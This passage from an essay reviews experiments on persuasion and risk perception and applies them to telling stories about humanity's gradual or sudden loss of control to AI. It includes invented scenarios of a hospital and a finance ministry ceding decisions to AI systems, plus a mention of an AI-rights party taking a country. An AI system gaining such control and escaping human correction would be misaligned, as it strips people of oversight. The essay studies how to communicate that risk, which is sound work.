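Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, compared stories with expert information, which is closer to the choice between a story and an argument. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and a control version only introduced the think tank. Each type came in two forms, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics and social effects. Each office was randomly assigned one of the six emails.

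Stories increased engagement by 34 percent relative to the control emails, and expert information increased it by 28 percent. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13.4 would have responded to a story and 12.8 to expert information. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. That was still a surprise, because governments work hard to get technical advice about AI, and legislators might be expected to prefer it.

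"Engagement" meant clicking a link, registering for an online seminar, or attending one. Engagement matters to campaigners because they can't persuade a legislator who never opens the message. But Schiff and Schiff didn't ask any legislators for their opinions, so the experiment can't show that a story changes minds.

The stories had little to do with losing control. In an article about the experiment, Schiff and Schiff give two examples: the growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. A legislator who clicked on the story about competition might have ended up wanting America to build AI faster, which is the response Karnofsky worries about. Emails about competition and emails about ethics did equally well, so a story may not need an individual victim to get attention.

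Offices in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage with emails using either approach. The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT came out. Many legislators have heard far more about AI since then, so the same emails might interest them less today.

### Who is the victim when everyone loses control?

Ward's result is a problem for gradual stories, because in many of them everyone loses a little influence and nobody gets hurt on any particular day. The account by Kulveit and colleagues has no characters. Sudden-takeover stories have the opposite problem, because they have billions of victims, too many for anyone to picture.

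A higher death toll may add little fear. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, asked people to imagine a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. Among 83 Spanish students, those who read about 100 deaths from the disease were 1.4 points more afraid, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who read about 10. Those who read about 1,000 were no more afraid than those who read about 100. The other dangers produced the same pattern, although two of these experiments had only 30 participants each.

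Participants could tell the difference between 100 and 1,000, since people in another experiment said that losing 1,000 euros would upset them more than losing 100. When Galesic and Garcia-Retamero asked how many deaths it would take to make someone as afraid as possible, the median answer was 100. In one group who also described their social lives, the median person had 77 relatives, friends and other regular contacts. The researchers suggest that people are most afraid of losing the people they know, and 100 deaths in a small community could include nearly all of them. The evidence from individuals was mixed. People with small social circles tended to name lower numbers, but the overall correlation between the size of someone's circle and the number they named was weak.

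Galesic and Garcia-Retamero didn't ask about a million deaths or extinction. If fear does level off, a story that ends with the death of everyone on Earth might frighten a listener little more than one that ends with the loss of their own town. A gradual story could then focus on one street or one hospital and be almost as frightening. But every danger in these experiments killed people within days, so the results don't show how afraid people would be of a future in which everyone stays alive and nobody can change anything.

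Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found that fear rose between 10 deaths and 100, while Ward's readers were more concerned after reading about one person than about many. Both results can be right, because fear for one's own community differs from sympathy for strangers. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero distinguish their finding from "psychophysical numbing", in which each additional victim in a distant disaster affects people less. A gradual story can try to evoke both feelings by following one person through events that would also happen to the listener.

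The choice of main character affects what the story is about. A worker who loses his job to a Hammer Bot is easy to sympathise with, but his story is about unemployment. A story about lost control might instead follow a mother who asks a hospital to reconsider her son's treatment. The doctor agrees with her but can't change the plan, and neither can the hospital's director. The health minister replies that the AI system has an excellent record. Even if the boy survives, listeners can understand that his mother has lost her say in his treatment.

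A story can also make the listener the main character, as CBS did with Hammer Co. Ashkinaze and colleagues went further and had people write about a future risk in their own lives with the help of an AI tool. In two experiments, the risk felt closer to these people than to those who read an expert's text, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, and closer than to those who wrote about an unrelated topic, by 0.80 and 0.90. By subtraction, the expert's text alone accounted for differences of about 0.44 and 0.52, so a campaigner could get roughly half the benefit from an ordinary text. The tool worked for people who disliked AI as well as for those who liked it, but its effect on attitudes was less dependable.

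### Are people right to fear sudden dangers more?

People react much more strongly to dangers that kill many people at once than to dangers that kill the same number over a longer period, according to earlier research described by Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*. Their example compares a danger that kills 100 people at once with one that kills ten people a year for ten years. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths increased.

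This may be bad news for gradual stories, but terrorism differs from diabetes or road accidents in more than speed. It is also rarer, gets more news coverage and has someone to blame. Bodemer and colleagues list several possible reasons for the stronger reaction, including that people feel they have little control over such disasters and that dramatic events come to mind more easily. A gradual story could also make people feel they have little control, since losing control is its subject, but it is less likely to provide a dramatic event that they remember.

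Psychologists have often called the stronger fear of sudden deaths a bias. Bodemer and colleagues argued that it makes sense, using computer simulations rather than an experiment on people's reactions. Victims of a sudden disaster die sooner than victims of a slow one, and if they are young, they also have fewer children. In their example, the sudden danger kills 100 people at once, while the slow one kills ten immediately and ten more at the end of each of the next nine years. The slow danger's victims live 4.5 years longer on average, or 450 years in total. In most of the simulations, the sudden danger took more years of life, and the difference was largest when it killed children or young adults.

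This justification for fearing sudden deaths depends on both dangers starting at the same time. Suppose instead that two stories about AI both end with humans having no control in 2045. In the sudden story, people keep full control until the last week. In the gradual one, they lose it at a steady rate over 15 years, so by 2045 they have lost the equivalent of seven and a half years of full control. By this measure, the gradual loss is worse. A listener could still find it less alarming, because 15 years seems long enough to do something about it.

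### A lake that stops freezing

None of this evidence isolates the effect of speed, because the simulations had no audience and the dangers people fear differ in many ways besides speed. Liu, Snell and colleagues came closer in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* by showing people the same slow trend in two forms.

Liu and colleagues told Americans about Townsville, a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Some participants then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen completely each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, and the underlying change was gradual in both.

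On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on Townsville at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 among those who saw temperatures, an effect size of about 0.4. People who saw the lake graph also thought that temperatures had changed more, although they hadn't seen any. The result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment, when they added a trend line to the temperature graph, and when they used records from five real lakes.

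Part of the explanation seems to be that people saw a sudden change that wasn't there. In another experiment, 73 percent of people who looked at a lake graph said it contained a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56 percent of those who looked at a temperature graph. Across both groups, people who saw such a point rated the effect of climate change 7.65, and everyone else rated it 6.7. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people who already thought climate change was dramatic may have been more likely to see a break in the graph.

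Liu and colleagues used a statistical model to explain the illusion. The model assumes that the lake had one chance of freezing each winter, θ₁, up to some year *i*, and another chance, θ₂, from then on. It then works out how likely each year is to have been the turning point (∝ means "is proportional to"):

$$P(\text{turn at } i \mid \text{record}) \propto P(\text{turn at } i)\times P(\text{record up to } i \mid \theta_1)\times P(\text{record after } i \mid \theta_2)$$

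For temperatures, the model does the same with two averages. A slightly warmer winter is within the normal variation around either average, so many years are plausible turning points. For the lake, the model's estimates are more concentrated on a few years, as were the participants' answers. But the model cannot represent steady change, so it shows where someone looking for a break would find one, not that a careful person would mistake a gradual trend for a sudden one.

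People may also have cared more about skating than about degrees. To check this, Liu and colleagues showed 200 people yes-or-no graphs with different labels. Some saw whether the lake froze, and others saw whether the winter was above or below 29°F. The labels made some difference when the trend was faint, but not when it was clear.

This experiment is more useful to a storyteller than a general warning that slow dangers are dull. The 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow* made climate change sudden by changing the facts, so that much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Liu and colleagues left the trend unchanged and showed it through an event that either happens or doesn't. A story about a finance ministry could do the same, as in the following invented record.

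| Year | Share of AI recommendations that officials override | Did officials write their own budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | Yes |
| 2033 | 22% | Yes |
| 2036 | 15% | No |
| 2039 | 9% | Yes |
| 2042 | 4% | No |
| 2045 | 1% | No |

Both columns describe a gradual loss of control. The percentages might seem to a listener like a concern for auditors, but anyone can understand a government that no longer writes its own budget. The last column also gives the storyteller scenes, such as the one in spring 2039 when officials write a budget without the system, unaware that it's the last time they will.

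The method can mislead people. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the published version of the research, presents it as improving communication "while maintaining scientific accuracy". Every point on the lake graph is accurate, but many people who see it wrongly believe there was a sudden change. A speaker who borrows the method should say that the process was gradual. They should also choose an event that matters in itself, because a dishonest speaker could pick whichever yes-or-no question made the change look most abrupt.

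### How quickly people get used to a change

A slow danger may also fail to alarm people because they stop noticing it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long people take to stop noticing unusual temperatures. They analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about the weather and compared the counts with local temperatures over the previous 15 years.

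People tweeted more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. But after more than five years of unusual cold at the same time of year, it no longer prompted extra tweets. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though those estimates are less precise.

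People still minded the temperatures. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, and these remained gloomier in extreme temperatures even after five to ten years. People's silence about a change is therefore poor evidence that they have adapted to it. A pollster studying how people feel about AI in public offices would have to ask about their experience there, as well as whether they had noticed anything new.

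If people judge a change by looking back a fixed number of years, then what they notice depends on its speed and not on how far it has gone:

$$\text{change people notice} = \text{speed of change} \times \text{years they look back}$$

Suppose a ministry hands another 3 percent of its decisions to AI every year. Someone who compares the present with four years ago sees a rise of 12 percentage points, whether AI now makes 20 percent of the decisions or 90 percent. If the ministry had handed over everything at a steady rate over five years, the same person would have seen a rise of 80 points after four years. Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their estimates to high-emissions climate projections. In those projections, the United States warms a great deal by 2100, yet about a quarter of the years are cooler than people would have come to expect.

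But the Twitter users were living through the change, while a gradual story covers 20 years in a few minutes. It puts the hospital's first month with an AI rota next to its tenth year, and the listener sees a difference that the staff would probably miss. The tendency to get used to slow change is therefore a good reason to tell such stories rather than evidence that they will fail.

The lake experiment suggests that this advantage is limited. Participants saw 80 years of Townsville's weather in a single graph, and the temperature curve still worried them less than the record of freezing. Any concern a gradual story causes may also fade when listeners return to workplaces where each new AI system will seem normal within a few years, though nobody has tested this.

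In a preliminary analysis, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county had been compared with its recent past, but they say more work is needed to connect this with support for climate policy. They also point out that they studied ordinary temperatures, and that people may find storms, fires and floods harder to get used to.

### Would the same happen with AI?

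The story form thus seems to help somewhat in describing a gradual loss of control, while the slow pace seems to make persuasion somewhat harder. The evidence on victims applies fairly directly, because Ward's texts were about AI. The evidence on pace applies less directly, because it comes from weather and deaths, and people already accept that winters get warmer and that people die. Liu and colleagues, for example, asked how much climate change had affected Townsville without asking whether climate change was possible.

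Someone who hears that a government could lose control to AI may still be deciding whether that could ever happen. For this person, a slow story might be easier to accept because it needs no explosive jump in ability, even if it is also less frightening. Suppose that 40 percent of listeners accept a gradual story and 30 percent accept a sudden one. On a ten-point scale, the people who accept the gradual story have a concern of 5, those who accept the sudden story have a concern of 7, and everyone else stays at zero. The averages are then

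$$0.40 \times 5 = 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.30 \times 7 = 2.1$$

The gradual story convinces more people but produces slightly less concern on average. If 45 percent accepted it, average concern would rise to 2.25, more than the other story produces. We can't tell from experiments on climate graphs which case is closer to the truth, because they measure only how alarming a danger seems to people who have no particular reason to doubt it.

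The size of the effect in the lake experiment probably won't carry over either. Townsville was fictional, but what happened to its lake had happened to real lakes, and Liu and colleagues got the same result with real records. A table of a finance ministry's decisions in 2045 would have to use invented numbers, and a sceptic can reject them all. A storyteller could avoid this problem by using a real record from an institution that already relies on AI, though it would cover only the early stages.

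People's existing beliefs may matter more than the pace of the danger. Liu and colleagues cite a Florida survey in which personal beliefs and party loyalty influenced people's sense of the risk more than the temperature changes they had experienced. Listeners with firm political views may likewise react the same way to a gradual story whether it takes five years or fifty.

The tendency to get used to slow change is the result most likely to apply to AI, since it depends on how people form expectations rather than on anything specific to weather. The comparison is imperfect, though, because officials may well notice the day their ministry starts using a new AI system, while nobody notices a tenth of a degree of warming.

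If acute events are harder to get used to, as Moore and colleagues suspect, a gradual story could include several of them without becoming a story of sudden takeover. Karnofsky's story does this with the bank that loses a huge sum and the country that falls to an AI-rights party. A story in which people lose control without any dramatic event would be a harder test of whether gradual stories persuade, and slowness seems most likely to weaken that kind of story.
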